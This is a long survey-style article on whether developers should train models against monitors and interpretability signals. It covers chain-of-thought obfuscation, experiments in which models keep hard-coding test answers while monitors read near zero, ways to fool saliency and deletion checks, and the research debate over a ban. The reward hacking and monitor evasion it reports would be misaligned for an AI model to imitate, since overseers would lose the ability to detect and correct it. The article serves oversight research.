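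OpenAI still uses the monitors. It applies them to the full record of Astra's work inside the company, including the chain of thought, and has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers let the model use tools. It calls preserving monitorability a core goal of its research, but also says the results show a need for auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

The decline makes some of the model's reported improvement harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which OpenAI presents as a sign of better alignment. Suppose the flags depend partly on the reasoning, and the monitor catches 90% of Sol's violations but only 70% of Astra's. If Sol committed 100 violations, it would receive 90 flags. Astra would receive half as many, 45, for about 64 violations,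 so violations would have fallen by about a third rather than half. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to advise readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the limitations of its monitoring.

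## Checking whether the model changed or only the signal

When developers train a model against a signal until it no longer shows misbehavior, either the model has stopped misbehaving or the signal has stopped detecting it. The training penalty falls in both cases, so developers cannot tell from the signal alone which one happened.

The model and the signal can also both change at once. Baker and colleagues' penalized model cheated less than the baseline, but the monitor missed nearly all of its remaining cheating.

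To find out whether a particular model changed or only the signal did, a developer needs a held-out check, meaning a test that played no part in the model's training. She can test the model's behaviour, delete the evidence that an explanation highlights, retrain the detector, or use a detector that reads a different signal.

### Testing the behaviour

The most direct check is to put the model in a situation where a reformed model and an obfuscated one would act differently. The lender's regulator could change only the race entry in applicants' files and count the decisions that change. Ross and colleagues did the equivalent by randomizing the shade of the grey squares, and Baker and colleagues did it by running the original versions of tests that the model could edit.

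Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show how much such a test can add. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on short Python problems and rewarded it for passing one visible test. Two hidden tests per problem checked whether the program worked more generally. A program that passed the visible test but failed a hidden one counted as a hack. In most hacks, the model had hard-coded the answer that the visible test expected.

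Before training against any monitor, Zhou and Tao tested four on 256 solutions, half of them hacks, from a model trained without a monitor. A language model that read the reasoning and the code did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.505. The other three did better, with AUCs of 0.775 for an activation probe and 0.751 and 0.732 for two monitors that score how early the model settles on its answer.

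These two monitors cut the model's reasoning off partway and have it answer immediately, several times. The score is the fraction of these answers that match the one the model gave after its full reasoning. One monitor averages the score over five cutoff points, and the other uses a single cutoff a quarter of the way through. The idea is that a model can settle on a hard-coded answer before doing any reasoning.

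Zhou and Tao then trained three models against each of the three monitors, changing only the random seed, and examined 128 solutions from each model. The table shows the results for the two monitors that score early answers, with one unmonitored run for comparison. Solutions not counted in either of the last two columns failed the visible test.

| Monitor used in training | Seed | Median score | Hacks | Passed all tests |
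|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| Five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| | 1 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| | 2 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
| | 1 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| | 2 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was zero in all six monitored runs, although the share of hacks ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. The mean score was no better a guide to how often the model hacked. With five cuts, it stayed between 0.014 and 0.019 in all three runs. With one cut, the run with the most hacks had the lowest mean, 0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154 in the other two.

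The probe failed for a different reason. All three models trained against it hacked at least 95% of the problems, while its score stayed at about one billionth from the first recorded training step. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the model's code, but the training software read it after an added exchange in which the model said it had answered truthfully. At that position, the probe scored almost everything near zero. The score was already that low before training could have changed the model, so this was not obfuscation. Scoring a few known hacks with the training software beforehand would probably have exposed the mistake.

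The six monitored runs are enough to show that the same low reading can accompany very different behaviour, since that takes only two contrasting runs. They are too few to show how often each outcome occurs or which monitor is better. Even if every run with one monitor had ended in near-total hacking and no run with the other had, a standard significance test would still give a p-value of 0.1.

It is also unclear whether the two monitors reduced hacking. The probe put hardly any pressure on the model, so four runs were in effect unmonitored, and all four ended in near-total hacking. Of the other six runs, three ended with less hacking. Even if the monitors had made no difference, there was about a one-in-six chance that all three of these runs would be in that group of six. Those three models might also have hacked more if training had continued past step 120. Zhou and Tao discarded another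 run, the first attempt at one cut with seed 0, because the model ended up failing even the visible tests.

Zhou and Tao's hidden tests can miss a hack, because a program that hard-codes enough cases may pass them all. They can also mislabel a genuine attempt as a hack if it has a bug that only a hidden test catches. In the five-cut run with seed 2, 86 of the 113 hacks were not hard-coded answers to the visible test, and Zhou and Tao leave open what they were. Some of the hacks in the three better runs may likewise have been ordinary bugs.

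Behavioural tests also detect misbehaviour only if it occurs during testing. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 cases, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. GPT-6 Astra could do this when testers told it to.

The regulator's swap of the race entry would also fail to detect a network that now uses postcode as a substitute for race. Where race and postcode are closely matched, a changed decision might show only how the network behaves on inputs unlike those in the data. Comparing approval rates between racial groups would help to detect a substitute, although the rates may also differ for other reasons, such as income.

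### Deleting the evidence

A deletion test, which removes whatever the explanation ranks highest, can be run without knowing in advance which feature the model should avoid. The test relies on the model treating the damaged input as the same case with some evidence missing. But a film review with a tenth of its words removed is unlike the reviews a classifier was trained on, so the classifier's confidence may fall because the text is unfamiliar.

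Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that a developer can exploit this difference. They studied ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let f(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let e be the words that the explanation highlights. The benchmark uses two scores:

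comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x)

Higher scores are better for both comprehensiveness and sufficiency (ERASER originally gave sufficiency the opposite sign). Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a review is positive, and 75% confident after the tester deletes the words the explanation highlighted. Comprehensiveness is then 0.15, which suggests that the explanation missed most of the evidence.

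Hsia and colleagues put a second network in front of the classifier to distinguish complete texts from the fragments that the test creates. Complete texts still went to the original classifier. When a text's highlighted words were missing, the system reported a probability of zero for the original prediction. In the example, this raises comprehensiveness to 0.90, the highest possible value, although the classifier's predictions and explanations for complete reviews have not changed.

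On a set of film reviews, adding the network raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on attention, from 0.26 to 0.83 for integrated gradients, and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. The F1 score for the predictions stayed at 92.4. Even randomly chosen words scored 0.65 with the added network, well above what any real explanation method scored without it. The paper prints the same figures for random words on a second dataset, so one set of figures may be a copying error, but the other methods show the same pattern on both datasets.

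A developer who has falsified a saliency map could therefore also build a model that passes a deletion test on the false map. A passing score is more trustworthy when the developer could not prepare for the test. Heo and colleagues, for example, trained their classifier to change its maps but did not train it toward any particular result on a deletion test.

One remedy is to delete the highlighted features from the training data as well, and retrain the classifier so that it can handle incomplete inputs. Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained classifier is no longer the one the explanation was supposed to describe. A network trained without the race column may learn to use postcode instead, so its unchanged accuracy would not show that the original network ignored race. Another proposal is to include randomly shortened texts in the original training, so that the model under test can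 handle them without retraining, but this requires the developer's cooperation.

A third approach, EVAL-X, gives the highlighted words to a separate evaluator trained to classify texts with randomly chosen words hidden. EVAL-X is meant to catch explanations that only encode the prediction. For example, a system might highlight "the" in every review it calls positive and "a" in every review it calls negative. The evaluator should be unable to classify reviews from those words.

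Hsia and colleagues got a code past this check by highlighting words that were more common in training texts of the predicted class. Choosing these words required the classifier's prediction but no information about how the classifier had reached it. With ten words per review, the evaluator was right 83.7% of the time. This was just within 10% of the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%, the limit they used for detecting a code. With 100 words, the evaluator was right 92.4% of the time, so the highlighted words were good evidence about the reviews without being evidence about the classifier's reasoning.

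A check can become a target even if nobody puts it into a loss or builds a model around it. Suppose a behavioural test wrongly passes 5% of cheating models. A developer trains 20 models, all of which cheat, and keeps any that passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If she reports only a model that passed, she may honestly say that she never trained against the test, but she still used it for selection. The regulator needs to know how many models she tried or run a test she has not seen.

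### Retraining the detector

If training has moved the information a detector reads, a new detector may find it again. In most of the experiments described earlier, newly trained probes recovered most or all of the accuracy that the original probes had lost. A developer can run the new detector on the trained model, using the same tasks as before. If it flags as much misbehaviour as the old detector did before training, the model has probably changed little. If it flags almost none but still catches known examples of misbehaviour, the training has probably worked.

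Known examples need independent labels and are scarce once a model has nearly stopped misbehaving. If a model cheats in 2 of 1,000 attempts, the developer has only two positive examples. She can get more by prompting the model to cheat, but Zhou and Tao cite research showing that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss hacks that arise during reinforcement learning.

A successful new probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. A lender's network might encode an applicant's race because race correlates with something else it uses, even if changing race had no effect on the decision. A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be encoded nonlinearly.

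### A detector of another kind

A developer who has trained against a model's written reasoning can look at its activations instead. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this on open models. The models were trained with a reward that combined task success with a monitor's verdict on their reasoning. They kept hacking, but their reasoning looked harmless to the monitor. Linear probes on the activations from that reasoning still detected the hacking with high recall.

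The paper uses two environments, one with programming problems that the model can solve honestly and one that rewards only hacking. High recall is less informative in the second, because a probe that flags everything also has perfect recall, and there may be few honest attempts for it to flag by mistake. The authors conclude that monitoring activations is more robust than monitoring the written reasoning. The experiment supports this when optimization pressure is applied to the reasoning, but it did not test optimization against the probes themselves. Earlier experiments showed that passing gradients through a probe can quickly ruin it.

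The same paper found that hacking made the activations during the reasoning less closely related to those during the answer. A probe that works on one part of a response might therefore fail on another. Zhou and Tao's probe also failed in this way, but for a more mundane reason.

Zhou and Tao later applied their probe at the correct position to the final solutions from all ten runs. This is close to a held-out check, since the probe had exerted almost no pressure during training. They used activations from each trained model, then activations from the unmonitored model as it read the same texts. They conclude that the average readings do not track how much the models hack.

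This is true of the first set of readings. The run with 88% hacks averaged 0.25, while a run with 16% averaged 0.54. But the second set separates the runs completely: the seven runs with near-total hacking averaged between 0.32 and 0.75, and the three others between 0.10 and 0.25. Zhou and Tao had fitted the probe to the unmonitored model's activations, so it unsurprisingly worked better there. Ten runs and a gap of 0.08 are not much evidence, and nobody had chosen a threshold in advance. But the result is more encouraging than their summary suggests, and it supports running a probe on a frozen copy when the activations of the model under test may have changed.

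A second detector helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of hacks independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same hacks, the second adds nothing. Training against one detector can also make the other fail. When Dimanov and colleagues penalized a plain gradient, the forbidden feature also fell in the rankings of five other explanation methods. Six explanations that ranked the feature low were therefore much weaker evidence that the model ignored it than six independent ones would have been.

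### Making saliency maps harder to manipulate

Researchers have also tried to train networks whose saliency maps are harder to manipulate. Most of this work deals with someone who alters an input slightly to change its map. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test their methods for reducing a network's curvature. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range to the photographs and measured the correlation between the gradient maps before and after.

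One network trained without weight decay had a correlation of 0.34 and an accuracy of 85.6%. A moderate penalty on the second derivatives raised the correlation to 0.84 and left accuracy unchanged. The two heaviest penalties raised it to 0.94 but reduced accuracy to between 80% and 82%. However, a network trained with some weight decay and no penalty on the second derivatives was more accurate than all of these, at 88.8%, with a correlation of 0.49. Random noise is also a weaker test than an alteration designed to change the map.

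*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces ATEX, a method meant to stabilize the gradient's direction without computing second derivatives. ATEX trains a network to keep its output the same when an image moves at right angles to its explanation. On deliberately altered FashionMNIST images, it kept the rankings of important pixels more stable than softplus alone did. When the alterations used in training and testing were made up to four times as large, accuracy fell from 88.4% to 87.0% on FashionMNIST and hardly changed on handwritten digits.

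*On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) later tested ATEX and found that it did much worse. The test used CIFAR-10 and Grad-CAM, whereas Tang and colleagues had developed ATEX for gradient maps. One attack changed each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 to make the map display a square without changing the prediction. Seven people judged sample maps to set how closely a map had to resemble the square for the attack to count as successful. ATEX did not prevent this attack. Three standard kinds of adversarial training, none of which takes the map into account, stopped it completely.

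This protection reduced accuracy on unaltered images from at least 91.6% in the original networks to between 74.6% and 79.8% with the three kinds of adversarial training. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that standard adversarial training is better than defences designed for explanations. One of their results is an exception if only the map matters. A method that also penalized changes in the map, trained on this particular attack, kept accuracy at 88.1%, and the attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images. But when the attack also targeted the prediction, the network classified only 3% of the images correctly.

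None of these results shows that the defences would stop a developer from falsifying a saliency map by changing the network. The developer controls the training and can leave the defence out. Adversarial training may not help even if it is included, since Heo and colleagues changed the saliency maps of a network trained that way.

A regulator with access to the weights could instead measure the network's curvature, since low curvature limits such falsification. Dombrowski and colleagues give an inexpensive way to estimate it. Let g be the output, H its matrix of second derivatives, and v a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

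‖H‖² = E[‖∇(v·∇g)‖²]

where E is the average over draws of v. The regulator computes the gradient, multiplies it by v to get a single number, and differentiates that number, which takes two backward passes per draw however many pixels the image has.

The estimate applies only to the inputs that the regulator tries. It also fails for ReLU networks, because they are made of linear pieces whose second derivatives are zero. Their gradients change abruptly at the boundaries between pieces, and the formula misses those changes. Even an accurate measurement would not expose the function 102x₁ − 100x₂ from the example with duplicate income columns, because it has no curvature. To detect that function, the regulator would need tangent-space projection or a query in which the two incomes differ.

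## The argument over using interpretability signals in training

AI safety researchers disagree about whether signals from inside a model should ever be used in training. A held-out check works only as long as nobody trains on it, so each signal a developer adds to the training objective leaves one fewer for checking the result. Researchers have argued about this mostly on blogs and forums, and the best-known warnings against the practice do not mention the saliency experiments, although those experiments bear on several points in dispute.

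### The warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an early and much-quoted version of the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 27, he writes that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The item is two sentences long and cites no experiment.

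Neel Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for the value of interpretability in *A longlist of theories of impact for interpretability* (2022). He was keen on using interpretability tools to audit finished models, but doubted that anyone could use them in training without the optimization pressure breaking them. He reasoned that a model ordinarily gets no feedback on how it represents its thoughts, so even one that deceives people perfectly through its outputs might not have learned to hide from a tool that reads its activations.

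Other people Nanda talked to held the opposite view. They argued that a sophisticated deceiver could fool the tool but a crude one could not, and that a model would have to become a crude deceiver before it could become a sophisticated one. Using the tool throughout training might therefore keep a model from ever becoming deceptive. The saliency results count against this argument, because the image classifiers of Heo and colleagues were not deceivers, yet a penalty was enough to falsify their maps. The results fit Nanda's reasoning better, since the penalty gave those networks the feedback he thought a model would normally lack.

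The warning became much better known in March 2025, when Baker and colleagues showed that a model penalized for planning to cheat could keep cheating while its reasoning looked harmless. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that people had speculated about this outcome in internal discussions since 2023 and probably earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) turned the warning into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. He argues that developers should train on a model's final output, and never on the method by which it produces that output or on any technique for analysing that method, because they need those techniques to find out that a model is misbehaving.

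Baker and colleagues had recommended only against strong pressure on the reasoning of the most advanced models, and only until someone finds a way to apply it safely. Yudkowsky allows that some of the pressure does good. The saliency results fit his "partially" better than Mowshowitz's "never". The networks of Dimanov and colleagues most likely lost part of their reliance on the forbidden feature and hid the rest. Mowshowitz's rule, taken literally, would have forbidden the attribution penalty of Ross and colleagues, which stopped a network from relying on the grey squares in the decoy digits. Ross and colleagues could confirm this because they had test images with random squares. Mowshowitz is concerned with cases where developers have no such test.

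Mowshowitz admits that his rule is hard to obey. In his view, even if no gradients come from the chain of thought, any use of a monitor's findings that affects a later model applies some selection pressure. Developers have also broken the rule by accident, as when Anthropic exposed reasoning to its graders. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that a developer who uses an affected model's reasoning to start training the next model may pass on the obfuscation. But it does not treat the incidents as typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company's risk report relied little on readable reasoning.

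### The missing link to saliency

Neither Yudkowsky nor Mowshowitz refers to any saliency experiment. Yudkowsky comes closest in item 25, where he dismisses graphs of a language model's attention because they can't show whether the model was planning to kill us. Pruthi and colleagues had shown three years earlier that training could also make attention misleading. Mowshowitz cites the experiment by Baker and colleagues as evidence. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might be made safe, quotes both warnings in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) and calls the argument completely right for language models, but he doesn't mention saliency either.

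These texts do not mention the earlier saliency work, so their warning does not rest on it, and the saliency results count as separate evidence for the warning. The authors may still have known about the work.

Quintin Pope connected saliency methods to the use of interpretability in training in week 3 of *Quintin's Alignment Papers Roundup*. He noticed that many alignment proposals include a step where interpretability guides training. These proposals usually assume tools that trace a model's internal computations, but nobody can yet run such tools throughout a full training process. Saliency methods are cruder but need little enough computation to use now, so Pope thought they were good for practising with imperfect and exploitable tools. He reviewed work by Ross and colleagues and several later attempts to improve models through their saliency maps, but he did not summarize any of the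 manipulation experiments.

His main conclusion, that developers should train the model to fit the saliency method, is almost the opposite of the ban. Before reading the papers, he had assumed that a saliency method must be correct whatever the model's weights. A developer can, for example, train the model so that altering low-scoring parts of an input affects the output less than altering high-scoring parts.

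An attribution penalty trains a model to produce a particular map, whereas Pope's method trains the model to behave as its map implies. His best evidence is VisFIS, a method for training models that answer questions about pictures. Its developers found that predictions were more accurate when explanations were both plausible and faithful, but not when they were only plausible. He also describes an experiment in which random highlights improved a model about as much as human ones did. He guesses that any such penalty makes a network respond more smoothly to its input. If so, better accuracy after an attribution penalty does not show that the network learned to use the features people had marked.

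Pope also proposed a test for ranking saliency methods. The researcher marks every feature that could reveal the right answer, penalizes attribution to all of them until the map shows none, and measures how far accuracy falls. Accuracy collapses if the method is hard to fool, because the network can't use those features without the map showing it. With a method that is easy to fool, the network can keep using them undetected, so accuracy falls less.

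Pruthi and colleagues had already run a similar test on their sentiment task, where attention to any part of the film review was forbidden. BERT stayed about as accurate as before, but the simplest network did no better than guessing. By Pope's measure, attention is therefore worthless for BERT and excellent for the simplest network. The result depends on the network as well as the method, so a good result on a small network is weak evidence about a larger one.

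### Keeping a signal in reserve

The argument for the ban is the same as the one for holding out test data. Researchers keep some examples out of training because a model's score on its training examples is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. If developers treat interpretability the same way, they never train on it and use it only to decide whether a finished model is acceptable.

Matt MacDermott uses an analogy to show why the difference matters in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). One person looks for a French speaker by asking passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first who can do it does speak French. Another person, Bob, puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person who can ask for a million pounds in French. A passer-by who speaks no French gets the sentence from ChatGPT and collects the money. Bob's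 winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street, because the reward gave everyone a reason to pass the test.

MacDermott concedes that reserving a poor detector for testing achieves little. If 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. A much better detector, which passes 90% of aligned models and 1% of misaligned ones, raises that chance to 48%, but the developer has to train about 53 models, on average, to get one that passes. Choosing one model out of 53 also favors models that fool the detector, though far less than thousands of weight updates that each push the reading down.

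This calculation treats every new model as an independent draw. A commenter on Nanda's list objected that AI projects are not coins one can reflip, and that a developer who doesn't understand her first failure will probably repeat it. Rohin Shah argued there that an audit changes nothing if it finds nothing wrong, and that if it finds a lethal model, a less careful developer may simply build one instead. He therefore preferred to use the tools in training, where they might prevent the deception, although he saw no need to choose between the two uses. A year later he added that he had undersold audits, because rivals who know that a company audits its models deeply may feel less need to race it.

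The saliency experiments show that a signal can be useless even if nobody trains against it, in which case a developer loses little by training on it. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from guided backpropagation barely depended on what the network had learned, though nobody had trained against the method. Nanda made a similar point about language models in 2026, when he wrote that he did not yet trust any lie detector and that AI companies' use of interpretability in their safety reports was still experimental.

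### Whether behaviour is different

By 2026 Nanda was defending research into training on model internals. Critics had attacked Goodfire for investing in it, fearing that the company would help leading AI developers undermine their own means of checking models. Nanda thought that nobody knew enough to rule the technique out, though he did not claim that developers should adopt it. He also thought that the ban held internals to a standard that people did not apply elsewhere. All training optimizes some proxy for what the developer wants. By convention, proxies based on behaviour are acceptable and those based on the chain of thought are not. Nanda saw no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour and forbid it on internals.

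The results on the decoy digits support his first point. When the network was trained only on its behaviour, by rewarding right answers without a further penalty, it learned to rely on the grey squares.

Developers still have a reason to trust behaviour more than internal signals. If the lender's developer successfully trains her network to approve certain applicants, it approves them, but if she trains it to show a low score on race, the score may fall while the network treats every applicant exactly as before. A behavioural proxy usually fails by not carrying over to new cases, whereas a saliency map can be false even on the training examples. This difference justifies extra suspicion of internal signals, but not a ban on using them in training.

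One commenter replied to Nanda that the essential thing is to have a detector that was not used in training. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check two earlier stages of the process that produces it, the chain of thought and, before that, the activations. If she trains on the activations and the bad behaviour can no longer be seen, she has no earlier stage to check. Another participant wanted the reserved test to be unlike anything used in training, and thought the chain of thought was the best candidate.

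Nanda replied that interpretability includes many techniques, so if training ruins linear probes, nonlinear ones may still work. So may activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Research on saliency partly supports each side. When Dimanov and colleagues penalized one kind of gradient, the forbidden feature also fell in the rankings of five other methods. When Wang and colleagues attached their facade to a text classifier, it dominated the gradient maps but left integrated gradients nearly unchanged. A second detector can therefore still work after training against the first, but a developer has to test whether it does.

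A commenter in a related discussion proposed training a language model against one of several misbehaviour detectors, then measuring how far the misbehaviour falls and how much worse the other detectors become at catching what remains. Dimanov and colleagues did part of this in 2020 with tables of personal data, but they did not directly measure how much their networks still relied on the sensitive feature. The proposed experiment would need to measure misbehaviour directly to avoid the same gap.

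The two sides also disagree about who should do this work. The commenter who insisted on a held-out detector expects companies to use any profitable technique until someone proves that it causes obfuscation, and thinks the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda expects outsiders to find any such proof quickly, and said he would probably assign the experiment to a research trainee.

### The easier way out

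Nanda's most specific argument is that gradient descent generally finds the easiest way to do well on the task. If the only way is to break the signal, the signal has to be extremely robust. But if the model can also do well in a harmless way, breaking the signal only has to be harder than learning the harmless way.

According to Mowshowitz, fooling the monitor in the experiment by Baker and colleagues was the better solution for the model but the harder one to find. The model therefore learned not to cheat under a little pressure, and learned to hide its cheating only when the pressure was much greater. Nanda agrees with him about this mechanism, but they differ over whether developers can count on stopping before that point.

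The results of attribution penalties mostly fit Nanda's argument, since networks tended to drop the features they could easily replace. But the argument doesn't account for the chest X-ray results. A harmless way to detect enlarged hearts was available, yet GradMask recovered little of the lost performance, probably because the networks found the same shortcut in pixels that the penalty didn't cover. A developer who relies on this argument has to know that the shortcut isn't available in some other form.

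### Frozen and retrained probes

Nanda was more worried about developers who keep retraining their probe, say every 100 steps, than about those who leave it frozen. A model can evade a frozen probe by moving information to other activations, where a new probe can still find it once the model's training is over. If the developer keeps retraining the probe, moving the information no longer works, and the model can evade the probe only in ways that defeat every probe of that kind. He expected retraining to make the technique better at changing behaviour, which he called unfortunate because it would tempt people to use it.

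A commenter objected that if a model has moved information once and a new linear probe could still find it, the same will probably happen again, so each retraining is no riskier than the first. Nanda answered that repeated retraining puts far more pressure on the ability to probe the model at all, which would eventually break. A few days earlier, in a comment on Byrnes's post, the same commenter had recommended retraining the probe at every step and letting the gradient pass through the fitting of the probe, so that the probe would automatically follow the information wherever it went. The commenter conceded that a model could still escape by encoding the information nonlinearly. Mowshowitz thought it hardly mattered whether a monitor was fixed or changed during training, since either kind should end up being fooled.

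The results of Libon and colleagues go against Mowshowitz here. As Nanda predicted, frozen probes failed to make their models much less harmful, and regularly updated ones succeeded. But the harm he feared did not appear, since new linear probes fitted after training worked about as well as probes had before it. His word "eventually" allows for worse results from longer training.

The saliency experiments are more like the commenter's proposal than like training against a frozen probe. An input-gradient map has no weights that could go out of date. Training recomputes the map from the current network at each step, and the gradient passes through that computation. A regulator who recomputes a falsified map therefore gets the same false map, whereas one who retrains a probe may recover the truth. This supports Nanda's worry only slightly, because a probe learns from labelled examples and can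 detect the information in a new place, while an input gradient always measures the same thing.

Nanda was also less concerned when the probe supplies only a reward and no gradient passes through it, and the experiments of Fel and colleagues support this view. One participant in the discussion went further, arguing that developers have long used probes this way without obvious harm, because a reward model is basically a probe on a language model's last layer. The comparison is loose because a reward model usually uses its own activations rather than those of the model being trained, so it is closer to a probe on a frozen copy.

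### Keeping the signal out of reach

Byrnes describes a kind of training, modeled on the human brain, that he thinks could avoid the problem. People feel distress when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must read learned beliefs and turn them into reward. This amounts to training with an interpretability signal. In his account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Desires score each thought or plan, and the reward adjusts those scores. It does not directly adjust the beliefs that the signal reads, so nothing pushes the beliefs to become unreadable. Language models lack this separation, so he accepts the warning for them unless interpretability someday becomes good enough that no bad thought would go undetected.

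Byrnes later added the qualification that if the belief system already contains a deceptive plan that the detector misses, and the system happens to try it, the reward will strengthen the habit of choosing it. One commenter suggested building the separation into AI systems by letting the signal's gradient reach only the weights that hold desires, but noted that nobody knows whether a competitive model has such weights or could be made to have them.

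The saliency work doesn't test this proposal, because every penalized map depended on the weights that the penalty was changing. In the closest test, Fel and colleagues ran a probe on a frozen copy of the model. Training could not change the probe's score for any given text, but the models still took the indirect route that Byrnes conceded, learning to write useless answers that the probe scored as harmless.

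### Conditions in place of a ban

Other writers accept the danger and ask when the training is worth the risk. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) argues that training against proxies for good behaviour can help produce it, and points out that current language models are fairly well aligned in some important ways. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, adds that an ordinary training objective already contains many proxies for alignment, because almost everything is at least slightly correlated with it. Some proxies should be used in training and others held back, and those held back determine how well a developer can measure alignment afterwards.

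*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* weighs the chance that training teaches a model to behave better in general against the risk that it selects for deception that is harder to detect. In a hypothetical case, a developer has caught her model misbehaving, and discarding it would mean a loss of c. If she trains against the monitor instead, there is a 10% chance that the model keeps misbehaving undetected, causing a loss of H. Training is the better choice if 0.1·H is less than c. She should therefore train if the model sometimes does careless work and H might be twice c, but discard it if it might sabotage her company and H might be a thousand times c. A participant in the discussion of that framework similarly thought it reasonable to train on flagged examples of misbehaviour that is frequent but does little harm each time.

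The 10% is hard to estimate. The saliency experiments offer no general figure for it, since similar penalties made one network stop using a feature altogether and left another using it as much as before.

Another proposal is to train against the signal only once, after all other training, and to keep the earlier version of the model for evaluation. Waiting until the end is not enough by itself, because Dimanov and colleagues changed the explanations of finished networks with just 100 further training steps, although their loss still rewarded accuracy, which the proposal would forbid. Keeping the earlier version is good advice, since Heo and colleagues needed the original network's maps to show that the manipulated network still relied on the same parts of the image.

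Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that researchers who can detect misalignment can test ways of removing it, even training against the detector, and that they learn more when the detector is more robust. A sceptic elsewhere in the debate asked how anyone could improve a method this way, since developers mostly can't tell whether they are making progress or losing their signal. Another commenter would ask anyone who trains on an internal signal why that signal should withstand optimization better than the misbehaviour does, and expected few to have an answer.

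The penalty used by Ghitu and colleagues partly ties saliency maps to the network's behavior, because it limits how the network behaves near each training example as well as what its map shows. This limit covers only the features that someone marked. A deception probe has no similar tie to behavior, because training can change its score without changing any of the model's outputs.
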